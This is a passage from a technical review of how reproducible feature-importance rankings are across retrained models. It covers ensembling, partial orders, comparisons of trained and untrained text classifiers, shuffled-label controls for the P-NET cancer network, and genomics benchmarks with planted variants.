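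Averaging over models does not settle the order of two exactly interchangeable features. Each is equally likely to have the higher average, however many models are used, although the gap between the averages shrinks as models are added. The expected top-1 overlap between two averaged rankings is therefore still 1/2 unless the analyst declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied if their mean difference is less than 1.96 standard errors.

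When the features differ slightly, the number of models needed to get their order right 95% of the time is about

M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the mean difference between their scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. The observed flip rate fell from 45% with one model to 30% with 25. It reached zero with 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so each average of 50 was probably the same average.

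Even a stable feature ranking may be specific to the dataset. In any finite sample, one of two equivalent features will happen to predict the outcome slightly better, and models trained on that sample will tend to rank it higher. Averaging over more of these models makes the ranking more reproducible, but a new sample could reverse it.

### How the choice of models changes the average

An average also depends on which models it includes. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* examines this with 10,000 logistic regression models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models cover every combination of 100 data splits and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

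The most strongly and most weakly regularised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly regularised models and in none for the weakly regularised ones. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. Correlation between genes probably contributes to this difference. A strong penalty makes each gene's weight depend mainly on its own association with cancer, so the weight is spread across correlated genes. With a weak penalty, the weight depends more on the information a gene adds beyond the other genes.

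Researchers often train models over a grid of regularisation strengths, average the explanations and report the top genes. In simulations of this practice, the reported panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with the most similar individual model. Where the researcher had centred the grid mostly determined which model this was, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 panels from a conventional grid. On average, these panels included about 3 of the 11 genes that only the most strongly regularised models ranked highly. Centring the grid on those models raised the average to about 9.

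If every repeat of the analysis used the same grid, the overlap between repeats could be high even though the selected genes depended on the grid. Two laboratories could each have a reproducible panel and still report different genes because they chose different grids.

### Ensembles with more consistent explanations

Combining the models' predictions produces a new model, called an ensemble, which has its own explanations. Black and colleagues propose selective ensembles, which take a majority vote and abstain if the majority is not clear enough. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten networks never gave conflicting predictions when trained with different seeds, and in most cases they abstained on only 1 to 5% of inputs. Their attributions were also more consistent than those of single networks.

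Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, looked for ways to get this consistency from fewer networks. They trained 1,000 networks per dataset that differed only in their starting weights. One method makes small random changes to a network's weights and averages the resulting versions. Another samples more networks from a path between two networks along which the error stays low. A third combines the two by sampling networks from these paths and then making small random changes to their weights.

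One test used a dataset of home-equity loans with 23 features and compared the models' top 5, counting a shared feature only if it pushed the prediction in the same direction. With a gradient-based explainer, mean agreement was 0.65 between single networks, 0.81 between ordinary ensembles of four, and 0.90 with the combined method. For two ensembles to have the same five features with the same signs about 40% of the time, ordinary ensembles needed 12 trained networks and the combined method needed 2.

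On German Credit with a version of SHAP, however, the combined method scored 0.81, about the same as the ordinary ensemble's 0.80. Higher agreement also does not in itself indicate a better model, because larger random changes to the weights could keep increasing agreement while accuracy fell. Ley and colleagues therefore allowed at most a one-point loss of accuracy.

### Leaving features unranked

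Another option is to leave some pairs of features unranked. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) ranks one feature above another only if every sufficiently accurate model does, which produces a partial order.

In one example, five networks were trained on synthetic data where two correlated features have exactly the same role. For an input with equal values of both, the second feature had the higher SHAP score when averaged across the networks, 4.65 compared with 3.90. One network, which had the second-lowest error of the five, ranked them in the opposite order. The partial order leaves the two features unranked, as the symmetry of the data suggests it should.

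Laberge and colleagues compared explanations of the price that each of 1,115 networks predicted for one expensive house. An averaged ranking of the 20 features orders all 190 pairs, but the networks all agreed on the order of only 34. They all ranked the large first floor as the most important feature. For bicycle rentals, the networks all agreed on the order of 4 of 21 pairs. Low humidity came first in the averaged ranking of reasons for an unusually quiet hour, but there was no other feature that every network ranked below it.

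Unanimity is a strict requirement, because one unusual model can remove a relation from the order and adding models can never restore it. The order also took hundreds of models to settle. A partial order may not have a well-defined top-K set, so researchers would have to compare the pairwise relations instead of using the overlap ratio.

### Comparing groups of features

Researchers can still use the overlap ratio if they count groups of correlated features instead of individual ones. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting each group's total attribution, with a warning that the order inside the group is unreliable. In their synthetic data with ρ = 0.9, the flip rate was 48% for features in the same group and below 2% for features in different groups.

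Group overlap needs its own correction for chance. In the earlier example with ten groups of five, a random list of ten features includes at least one from any given group 69% of the time. Two random lists therefore have an expected group overlap of 0.69, compared with 0.2 for individual features. Larger groups raise the expected overlap further, and if all the features belonged to a single group, it would always be 1. For this reason, researchers should define the groups before they compare the models.

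Grouping also loses distinctions that may matter. A resistance gene and a harmless gene that bacteria inherit with it would fall into the same group, and a laboratory would still have to test which one causes the resistance.

### Whether an averaged explanation describes any model

An average across models may not describe any of them, as Zhao and colleagues' averaged gene lists showed. If one loan model relies on income and an equally accurate retrained copy relies on the debt-to-income ratio, the average gives each feature half the credit, which is wrong for both models.

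*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* gives another example from real data, in which the model from a published biomarker analysis was refitted on 20 resamples of the patients. Even the refitted model most similar to the averaged panel had only 23 of the panel's 50 genes in its own top 50, and no gene in the panel was in all 20 models' top 50. In the logistic regression study, the closest model shared 41 genes with the panel, but for 43 of 50 simulated researchers, the panel combined genes from strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any model the researcher had fitted.

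Caraker and colleagues reply that DASH is meant to explain what the training procedure tends to produce, not any single model. A biologist who wants to know which genes this kind of model tends to use is asking about the training procedure, so an average over the models it produces is a reasonable summary. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own scores alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

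The reply is weaker for decisions about individuals. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan applications with five correlated income features and 25 models, and the main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants. They suggest basing refusal notices on the average across models, which would make the notices consistent. However, a notice could then give a reason that played little part in the deployed model's decision.

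A lender could avoid this by deploying the average of the models as well. Laberge and colleagues note that, for methods such as SHAP, explaining the average model gives the same scores as averaging the individual models' explanations. The averaged explanation would then describe the model that made the decision, but the lender would have to run many models for each applicant.

An explanation of the training procedure must also specify that procedure in full, including the range of settings. Two researchers who average over different regularisation grids describe different procedures, even if they use the same data and the same kind of model.

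## Text classifiers: comparing trained models with an untrained one

Two trained models can rank the same features highly because both learned that those features matter, or because they shared something before training. Averaging over more models can't separate these causes if all the models shared it. If an untrained model's top-K list overlaps with a trained model's list as much as a second trained model's list does, training probably contributed little to the agreement.

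Researchers developed this control for images and then applied it to text classifiers, whose features are tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks).

### Earlier tests with seeds and random weights

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers for tasks such as judging film reviews, using ten random seeds for each. They ranked tokens mainly by attention, the weights a network uses to combine its tokens, and compared the top 20% between seeds. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important tokens differed, and gradients and LIME showed similar patterns. If these figures are Jaccard distances (1 − J), the measure they used for top tokens, the overlap ratio was between 0.57 and 0.75, compared with 0.20 by chance.

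Repeatedly replacing a network's weights with their running average during training also made the explanations more consistent. But the experiments didn't include an untrained network for comparison, so we can't tell from the results how much of the overlap came from training.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already compared trained image classifiers with untrained ones. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the explanations. Plain gradients changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random, so it can't explain what a network has learned.

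For Integrated Gradients, rankings of pixels by the magnitude of their scores stayed similar, but the correlation between signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies the difference between each pixel's value and its value in the reference image by a gradient, so a pixel that matches the reference scores zero whatever the weights are.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative. A high similarity score is not conclusive either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that such scores can stay deceptively high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation.

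### Sixteen classifiers and four explanation methods

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured both kinds of agreement with Jaccard similarity. They used four datasets: 4,846 financial headlines, 9,613 sentences from film reviews, 50,000 full film reviews, and 397,907 short biographies classified into 28 professions. For each dataset they built classifiers on four pretrained encoders: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. In each classifier, the encoder turns tokens into vectors, and two new classification layers make a prediction from the average of those vectors.

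Each of the 16 combinations had three models. Two were trained with different starting weights in the classification layers. The third, the untrained model, was a copy of the first with its classification layers reset to random weights.

Zafar and colleagues explained up to 1,000 test texts per combination with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They compared the top 25% of tokens only for texts where both models predicted the same class, because the attributions explain the predicted class.

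| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained | Combinations where the two differ by at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 of 16 |

Two random lists, each containing a quarter of the tokens, would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.14, so all four methods look fairly stable compared with chance. A correction for chance of the same form as Kuncheva's gives values between 0.49 and 0.63. With the untrained model as the baseline instead, the corrected value is about 0.5 for SHAP, about 0.1 for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and just below 0 for plain gradients. The results were similar for the top 10% of tokens.

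For plain gradients, the untrained model's top tokens also seem to include most of the tokens that the trained models agree on. A Jaccard similarity of 0.68 corresponds to an overlap ratio of about 0.81. If the second trained model's list and the untrained model's list each contain 81% of the first trained model's top tokens, at least 62% of those tokens must be in both. So on a text with these average values, the untrained model's list would include at least three quarters (62/81) of the tokens that the two trained models agreed on.

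Plain gradients gave the same top eight tokens for a trained and an untrained model on a headline about Nokia's falling share price. These tokens included a comma, a full stop and "Friday". Two trained models both predicted a positive opinion for one sentence from a film review, but shared only two of their top six tokens, "at" and "yarn". *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that preferences for particular words or positions can come from the attribution method, the kind of model or the seed. A preference that comes from the method would raise the overlap between any two models, trained or not.

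Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the untrained models. For BERT on film-review sentences, the prediction changed after they removed 26% of the tokens in SHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. They count this as a failure because explanations of an untrained model did better than random ones. But an untrained network's predictions still depend on its input, so a faithful explanation should beat random deletion. The overlap results are better evidence that some explanations depend little on training.

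### What the untrained model inherits

The untrained models kept their encoders, so they could agree with trained models because of what the encoder had learned. This matters especially for gradients because, by the chain rule, a token's gradient combines how sensitive the classification layers are to the encoder's output with how sensitive that output is to the token. Resetting the classification layers changes only the first part. Tokens that strongly affect the encoder's output therefore tend to have large gradients whatever the classification layers have learned, and a list of those tokens can still be faithful to the model as a whole.

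The untrained model may also have inherited some training on the task. Zafar and colleagues trained either none of the encoder's layers or the last two, depending on which worked better. When they trained two layers, the untrained model kept the first model's versions of them, while the second trained model had its own. The untrained model therefore shared more of the first model's encoder than the second trained model did, which may have raised its overlap.

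The untrained models' accuracies suggest that they inherited a lot of information relevant to the task. With two balanced classes, random classification layers should be right about half of the time if the encoder's output is unrelated to the answer. On the two film-review datasets, five of the eight untrained models were right only 20 to 30% of the time, and one was right 80% of the time. Swapping the labels would turn an accuracy of 20% into 80%, so these encoders must already have separated positive from negative reviews.

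SHAP's low overlap with the untrained models may come partly from reversed signs. SHAP scores can be negative, unlike the lengths of the tokens' gradient vectors, which Zafar and colleagues used for the gradient-based methods. If the random layers reverse the effect of praise and criticism, a word that raises the predicted class's score in the trained model may lower it in the untrained one. The word would then move from the top of a signed ranking to the bottom, much as in Adebayo and colleagues' signed comparison. Ranking SHAP scores by magnitude would show how much of the low overlap comes from these reversals.

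Some of the control values are also unreliable. The untrained RoBERTa model for full reviews seems to have predicted the same class for every text, and its SHAP lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.85 with the trained model's. Excluding that value lowers SHAP's average from 0.29 to 0.25. On the biographies, the untrained models were right at most 3% of the time, so they probably agreed with the trained models on only a small share of the texts.

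### Implementation invariance

Zafar and colleagues also treat the disagreement between trained models as a failure of the explanation methods. Their argument relies on implementation invariance, a principle that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed for attribution methods in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It requires attributions to be identical for functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. Training might reach either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which set it reaches.

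Gradients satisfy the principle because they depend only on the function. Integrated Gradients also satisfies it because it adds up gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad and SHAP do too. So if two networks have different attributions under one of these methods, and sampling noise doesn't explain the difference, they compute different functions.

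Zafar and colleagues call their trained models almost functionally equivalent because each pair made the same prediction for 88 to 98% of test texts. But functional equivalence requires equal outputs, not just the same predicted class, and Black and colleagues proved that identical predictions put almost no constraint on gradients. Outputs must also match on inputs outside the test set. McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 classifiers from one pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that these models scored almost the same on the standard test but varied widely on sentences designed to make shortcuts fail. Some used syntax, while others mostly compared which words appeared and might conclude from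 "the doctor paid the actor" that the actor paid the doctor.

The explanation methods run the models on inputs that are unlike the test texts. SHAP removes tokens, and Integrated Gradients follows a path from a sequence of uninformative tokens to the real text. Two models could classify every review identically but respond differently to a review with half its words missing. Their explanations would then differ, and both could be faithful. So low overlap between trained models doesn't show that an explanation method violates implementation invariance.

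Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, mention an objection to the principle, which is that two different algorithms can reach the same answer. If an explanation should describe how a network computes its answer, networks that compute the same function in different ways should have different explanations.

Their own experiment used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction's score back through the network and divides it among the tokens. From 200 versions of a French language model trained to separate news from opinion articles, they selected 100 whose accuracies did not differ significantly. The correlation between these models' explanations was about 0.15 for one news article and 0.4 for another. The explanations for two seeds emphasised punctuation and conjunctions in one article, while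 those for a third emphasised words such as "parties" and "government". LRP does not satisfy implementation invariance, so some of this variation could come from differently arranged weights rather than different functions.

### Redundant words

Zafar and colleagues suggest that models may disagree because text is redundant. A favourable review may praise the film in several places, and each model can rely on different words of praise, as with correlated features in a table. Consistent with this, they had to remove on average 49 to 72% of the tokens at random before a trained model's prediction changed.

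SHAP's Jaccard similarity between trained models was 0.65 for full reviews, which average 227 words, and 0.64 for single sentences, which average 19. If redundancy lowers the overlap, it might be expected to do so more in full reviews. The similar scores are only weak evidence against this idea, since the top quarter of a long review has room for many redundant words.

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* describes an experiment without this redundancy. Loncour, Bogaert and Staerdaert generated ten-word sentences in two classes that differed in a single word, "John" or "James". They selected 100 models with perfect accuracy from 200 trained models and measured how well each model's LRP explanation correlated with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1, as the redundancy hypothesis predicts.

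Replacing "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, lowered the correlation for that class to about 0.7. Redundant evidence can't explain this drop, because no particular word in those sentences supports the class. Individual models agree with each other even less than this, because an average over many models contains less noise than one model does. If models vary independently around the average, 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two individual models.

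They also found that explanations were more stable for classifying abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics than for separating news from opinion. They suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the two tasks also differed in language, text length and pretrained model.

### Ranking sentences instead of tokens

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, repeated both comparisons with whole sentences as features. With SHAP, sentences gave higher agreement than tokens between trained models in 8 of 12 combinations of dataset and encoder, and the four exceptions were all on Wikipedia articles. Sentences also gave lower agreement than tokens with the untrained model in 10 of the 12 combinations. With Integrated Gradients, sentences improved agreement between trained models in most cases but did worse in the comparison with the untrained model.

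For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical between trained models in 53% of reviews. In 49% of reviews, the trained and untrained models' top quarters shared no sentences. Complete overlap and no overlap are both more likely when the lists are short. In a review with eight sentences, two random lists of two would share no sentences 54% of the time and be identical 4% of the time. The agreement between trained models was therefore well above chance, while the overlap with the untrained model may have been close to chance.

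The study also raises a doubt about SHAP's token lists. When Zafar and colleagues reran SHAP on a single BERT model for film reviews, the median advantage of sentences over tokens in Jaccard similarity was 0.62. Jaccard similarity can't exceed 1, so for at least half of the reviews, token lists from the same model had a typical similarity of at most 0.38. Yet in the earlier study, two different BERT models had an average similarity of 0.68 on film reviews. One possible explanation is that the earlier comparison used the same random subsets of tokens for both models, which would give them similar sampling errors and make their lists agree more.

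### How much agreement comes from shared pretraining

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compared classifiers with a frozen encoder, where only the classification layers are trained, with classifiers whose encoder is also trained. They trained each kind with 100 seeds and listed each classifier's top seven words in a 51-word text. With a frozen encoder, the 100 lists together contained only 10 different words. With a trained encoder, they included most of the words in the text. High overlap between classifiers with a frozen encoder may therefore reflect the encoder more than what training on the task tends to produce.

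Shared pretraining may also explain why Caraker and colleagues found less disagreement between models when they ranked tokens by how much attention each received. Across five models fine-tuned on film-review sentences with different seeds, the mean rank correlation was 0.96, and 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs were unstable. All five models started from the same pretrained network, and a short round of fine-tuning may hardly change its attention.

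A stronger control would also randomise the encoder, which Zafar and colleagues left for future work. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised whole language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They were testing sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations with learned features. The autoencoders often had similar scores on common quality measures whether the language model was trained or random.

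Researchers can also compare models that share no pretrained weights. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides language models of five sizes, each pretrained with ten seeds. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention each token receives in different models. Agreement averaged 0.82 between Pythia models of the same size pretrained with different seeds, and 0.97 between a base model and a version further trained to follow instructions. The comparisons between seeds used longer texts, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a new pretraining seed seems to change attention more than further training does.

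## A prostate cancer network: reproducible rankings from shuffled labels

Untrained networks show how much two models agree before they learn a task. Training can add agreement unrelated to the task, because every run uses the same architecture, which can favour some features whatever the data. Researchers can measure this agreement by fully training the network on data with no signal. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) did so in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* with P-NET, a network that predicts whether a prostate cancer is metastatic (has spread).

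### A network with a node for every gene and pathway

In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained P-NET on tumours from 1,013 patients. Of these, 680 were primary cancers and 333 were metastatic cancers that had become resistant to hormone treatment.

P-NET has three inputs per gene, which record whether the tumour has a mutation in the gene, extra copies of it or missing copies. These feed into a single node for that gene. Each gene node feeds into nodes for the biological pathways that the gene belongs to, and these feed into broader pathways, over five pathway layers in total. The connections come from Reactome, a public database of pathways. To enforce them, the network multiplies each layer's weights W by a mask M, which is 1 where Reactome records a link and 0 elsewhere:

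y = tanh((M ∘ W)ᵀ x + b).

Here x is the layer's input, y is its output, b is a set of learned constants, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same nodes.

Unlike the hidden nodes in most networks, each one in P-NET stands for a named gene or pathway, so a ranking of nodes can be read as a ranking of biological candidates. Elmarakeby and colleagues scored the nodes with DeepLIFT, which takes the difference between the network's output for a patient and its output for a reference input, and divides it among the nodes of a layer. They added up each node's scores over the test patients and took the absolute value of the total. The highest-ranked genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known drivers of prostate cancer, and the less expected MDM4. When the researchers disabled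 MDM4 in four prostate cancer cell lines, cell viability fell by about 50 to 80%.

A node named after a pathway does not necessarily represent that pathway. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* describes experiments in which one network learned to reproduce the outputs of a second network with identical wiring. Even with noiseless data, the first network could match the outputs perfectly without recovering the second network's gene-to-pathway weights or the activity of its pathway nodes.

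### Retraining with fifty new seeds

Esser-Skala and Fortelny reproduced the published P-NET and then trained it 50 more times with different seeds. The new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept similar importance scores, but a considerable number did not. In the fifth and sixth layers, the node that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the replicates. Since the choice of seed is arbitrary, there is no reason to prefer the published ranking to the others.

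They found far less stability in DTox, a similarly designed network that predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic. *Knowledge-guided deep learning models of drug toxicity improve interpretation* (2022) introduced DTox as a way to infer the pathways through which a compound causes harm.

Across DTox networks trained with different seeds, the correlation between node scores ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At a correlation near −1, the top-K sets by signed score would have almost no nodes in common, although the top-K sets by magnitude could still be nearly identical.

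Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging scores over replicates, but an average keeps any preference that all the replicates share.

### Two kinds of data without a signal

To look for such a preference, they trained P-NET on two kinds of artificial data, again with 51 networks for each.

One control made all genes equally informative by marking every gene as mutated and present in extra copies in each metastatic tumour, and as normal in each primary tumour. Any single gene therefore predicted the outcome perfectly. The networks classified almost every test tumour correctly, yet their nodes had clearly different importance scores, and these differences were reproducible across seeds.

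The other control kept the real tumours but assigned the labels "metastatic" and "primary" at random. The networks could no longer learn anything that would hold for new patients, and they did about as well as guessing on the test data. Their importance scores were again reproducible and similar in scale to those from real labels.

The real-label scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the shuffled-label scores and 0.25 with the equal-input scores. Squaring these shows that a straight-line fit to the shuffled-label scores would account for about 23% of the variation in real-label scores, and a fit to the equal-input scores about 6%. Most of the variation therefore doesn't follow either control, but someone who saw only the agreement between seeds could not have identified the part that does.

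The reproducibility under shuffled labels may have a cause besides the architecture. The study's methods describe one random relabelling of the patients, which suggests that all 51 networks learned from the same shuffled labels. With more than 9,000 genes and about 810 training patients, some genes will correlate with any set of random labels by chance, and every network could have picked up the same ones. Using a new shuffle for each run would remove this source of agreement. The equal-input control avoids this problem because it contains no chance differences between genes.

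### How wiring produces agreement

In biological networks, a few nodes are highly connected and many have only a few links. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, showed the effect of this unevenness in a small simulation where node A drew on two lower nodes and node B on eight. All the inputs predicted the outcome equally well, but B received the higher weight because it had access to more of them.

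In P-NET, importance scores correlated strongly with two measures of a node's position, both with real labels and with shuffled ones. Reachability is the number of nodes that have a path leading to a given node, and betweenness reflects how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it.

Elmarakeby and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They divided a node's score by its number of direct connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the mean. But this correction leaves most nodes unchanged and ignores indirect connections. Esser-Skala and Fortelny still found the bias in the corrected scores.

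The number of inputs can't explain differences between genes, however, because every gene node in P-NET has exactly three. Under the equal-input control, the input values are also identical for all genes, so consistent differences must come from the connections from each gene to its pathways. With shuffled labels, the tumours keep their real mutations, and a gene altered in many patients has more opportunity to affect the output than one altered in a few. This may be why the shuffled-label scores resemble the real ones more closely than the equal-input scores do.

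The network's wiring can also hide the instability that interchangeable features usually cause. If one of these features has a better-connected node, it can rank above the others in every model, and the overlap ratio will be high even though the data give no reason to rank that feature higher.

Training methods that make rankings more stable don't remove the influence of the network's wiring. In another simulation by Fortelny and Bock, the weights of two redundant nodes had a correlation of −0.79 across runs, because a run that relied more on one node relied less on the other. Dropout, which forces the network to spread its weights, changed the correlation to 0.99. In a network that modeled the response of immune cells, 10% dropout raised the median correlation between replicates from 0.737 to 0.912, but they still had to correct for wiring, which would otherwise have dominated the results.

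### Subtracting the control scores

To correct P-NET's scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny first adjusted the real-label and shuffled-label scores so that both sets had the same distribution. They then subtracted each node's average shuffled-label score from its average real-label score. A positive result means that a node matters more than it would without a signal.

AR, the gene for the receptor that responds to male hormones, had a strongly positive corrected score. MDM4's score was also positive, though less strongly, which fits the earlier cell experiments. TP53 had a negative score, and they conclude that its high rank comes from network bias.

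TP53 may still be relevant to metastasis, and other evidence already links it to advanced prostate cancer. Because the two sets of scores have the same distribution, a gene that ranks first in every shuffled-label run can't have a positive corrected score, however strongly it is associated with the disease. The correction can therefore show that wiring and mutation frequency would be enough to give TP53 a high rank, but not that TP53 has no real effect.

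Whether the top nodes stand out also depends on the control. They scored far higher on real data than in the equal-input networks, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny took this as a sign that the nodes were reliable. But some of the same nodes no longer stood out when compared with the shuffled-label networks.

They then trained P-NET to predict metastasis separately in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, using between 717 and 1,668 samples for each. Correlations between the raw scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. They interpret the fall as evidence that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer.

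The high raw correlations suggest that much of the ranking had little to do with the particular disease, although some genes may matter in several cancers. The drop in correlation after the correction is weaker evidence that the corrected rankings are right. Subtracting anything the cancers have in common, including shared biology, lowers the correlation. Chance associations in each cancer's shuffled labels would also lower it, because the subtraction carries them into the corrected scores.

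### A different baseline for the overlap ratio

The study compares scores and correlations and doesn't report top-K overlap, but its controls suggest a better baseline for measuring it. The usual chance level, K/d, assumes every feature is equally likely to make the list, but P-NET ranks particular nodes highly even when the labels carry no signal. A stricter baseline is r₀, the mean overlap between lists from networks trained on real labels and lists from networks trained on shuffled labels. It can replace K/d in Kuncheva's formula.

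Suppose two networks trained on real labels share 14 of their top 20 genes, so r = 0.70. With 9,229 genes, the overlap expected by chance is 0.002, so Kuncheva's index is also about 0.70. If each list shares 10 genes with a typical list from a network trained on shuffled labels, r₀ is 0.50 and the corrected value is only 0.40.

The overlap between two shuffled-label networks is a less suitable baseline. Both could list the same 20 genes even if none of those genes ever appeared in the real-label lists, and this would not explain the overlap between the real-label networks. As with TP53, a corrected value near zero would mean that the overlap needs no biological explanation, not that the shared genes are unimportant.

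### Whether later models use these controls

Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-inspired models and found only one whose developers had trained replicates and only one, DTox, whose developers had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels. DTox's wide spread across seeds shows that comparing against shuffled labels can't replace training replicates.

Later work has only partly adopted such controls. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers on networks of this kind. Of these, 54 compared a model with neural networks that lacked biological wiring, and 22 with other biologically informed models. The review's discussion of robust explanations cites the P-NET study and DeepBINN, a model that ranks pathways over repeated random starts.

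The group behind P-NET has since begun to measure top-K overlap. In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed the mean Jaccard similarity of the top 20 genes across runs. Random forests and support vector machines were the most stable, and P-NET was more stable than denser neural networks. P-NET's pathway scores were also more consistent than those of a network with the same number of connections placed at random. They take this as a sign that P-NET's connections represent relevant biology.

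Uneven wiring could produce the same result. Random wiring spreads links more evenly, so fewer nodes have enough connections to rank highly in every run. Glettig and colleagues found that importance was also more evenly distributed in the random network. They describe no control with shuffled labels or equal inputs, either of which could help separate the two explanations. If P-NET's pathway scores were just as consistent with shuffled labels, their consistency would not be evidence of relevant biology.

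A separate test randomises the network's wiring but keeps the real labels, to see whether the particular biological connections matter. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 models in *Sparsity is All You Need* and found that the randomised versions predicted at least as well as the originals. Importance rankings from the original and randomised versions had a correlation of 0.40 for one model and 0.56 for another, so rewiring preserved part of each ranking.

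For a third model, Caranzano and colleagues counted known tumour-related features in the top 100 and found 21 with biological wiring and 20 with random wiring. They call this an almost identical overlap, but the counts don't show how many features the two lists share, and the 21 and the 20 could be entirely different features.

Kraljevic's (2025) master's thesis, *A Permutation-Based Approach Applied to Biologically Informed Neural Networks*, uses networks trained on shuffled labels to estimate how important each pathway would appear without a signal, then checks how unusual the real score is. Kraljevic evaluated this measure by how well it identified the pathways that a standard statistical test found significant in lung cancer data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new measure scored above 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for raw importance. This improvement shows closer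 agreement with an established method, but not necessarily a more accurate list of pathways, because the standard test's results are not known to be correct.

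## Tests with known answers: whether consistent explanations are also correct

Training on shuffled labels shows how much agreement arises without a signal, but not whether the top features on real labels are the right ones. Researchers can check this directly when they know the relevant features, because they planted them in the data or people marked them by hand.

### Planted variants in real genomes

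Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, which are positions in the genome where people differ. The data came from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. To have some known answers, they added 400 artificial variants. For each one they chose a correlation ρ with a magnitude between 0.018 and 0.070, and computed for every participant

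z = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) e,

where y is height (adjusted for age and sex, and rescaled to a variance of 1) and e is random noise. They then converted z into 0, 1 or 2 copies of the variant. Because they derived the variants from the heights, the planted variants are known associations with height and not literal causes of it.

They adapted this method to make four kinds of variant, with 100 of each. Every copy of an additive variant has the same effect, one copy of a dominant variant has the full effect, and a recessive variant has an effect only in people with two copies. The epistatic variants came in 50 pairs, in which each variant alone is almost useless for predicting height but the two together are informative.

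Recall is the share of planted variants that an explanation method ranks in the top 1%, measured on one network trained on the real and planted variants together. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.01.

A second network, used to estimate precision, also received a decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling the variant's values between people to remove any link with height. If the top of the ranking contains R real variants and D decoys, about D of the real variants are probably there by chance too, so the estimated precision is 1 − D/R. For plain gradients, the top 1% contained about 10,800 real variants and 900 decoys, which gives a precision of 0.92.

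To measure consistency, Reynolds and Pan trained ten more networks on only the real variants, varying the starting weights and the order of the training data. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its importance across the ten networks by its mean importance, then reported the median of this ratio over all variants.

| Method | Smoothing | Median variation across networks | Planted variants in top 1% (of 400) | Precision in top 1% |
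|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | No | 0.38 | 234 | 0.92 |
| Plain gradients | Yes | 0.41 | 235 | 0.92 |
| Gradient SHAP | No | 0.45 | 161 | 0.77 |
| Gradient SHAP | Yes | 0.43 | 244 | 0.85 |
| DeepLIFT | No | 0.46 | 160 | 0.77 |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | 0.43 | 244 | 0.85 |
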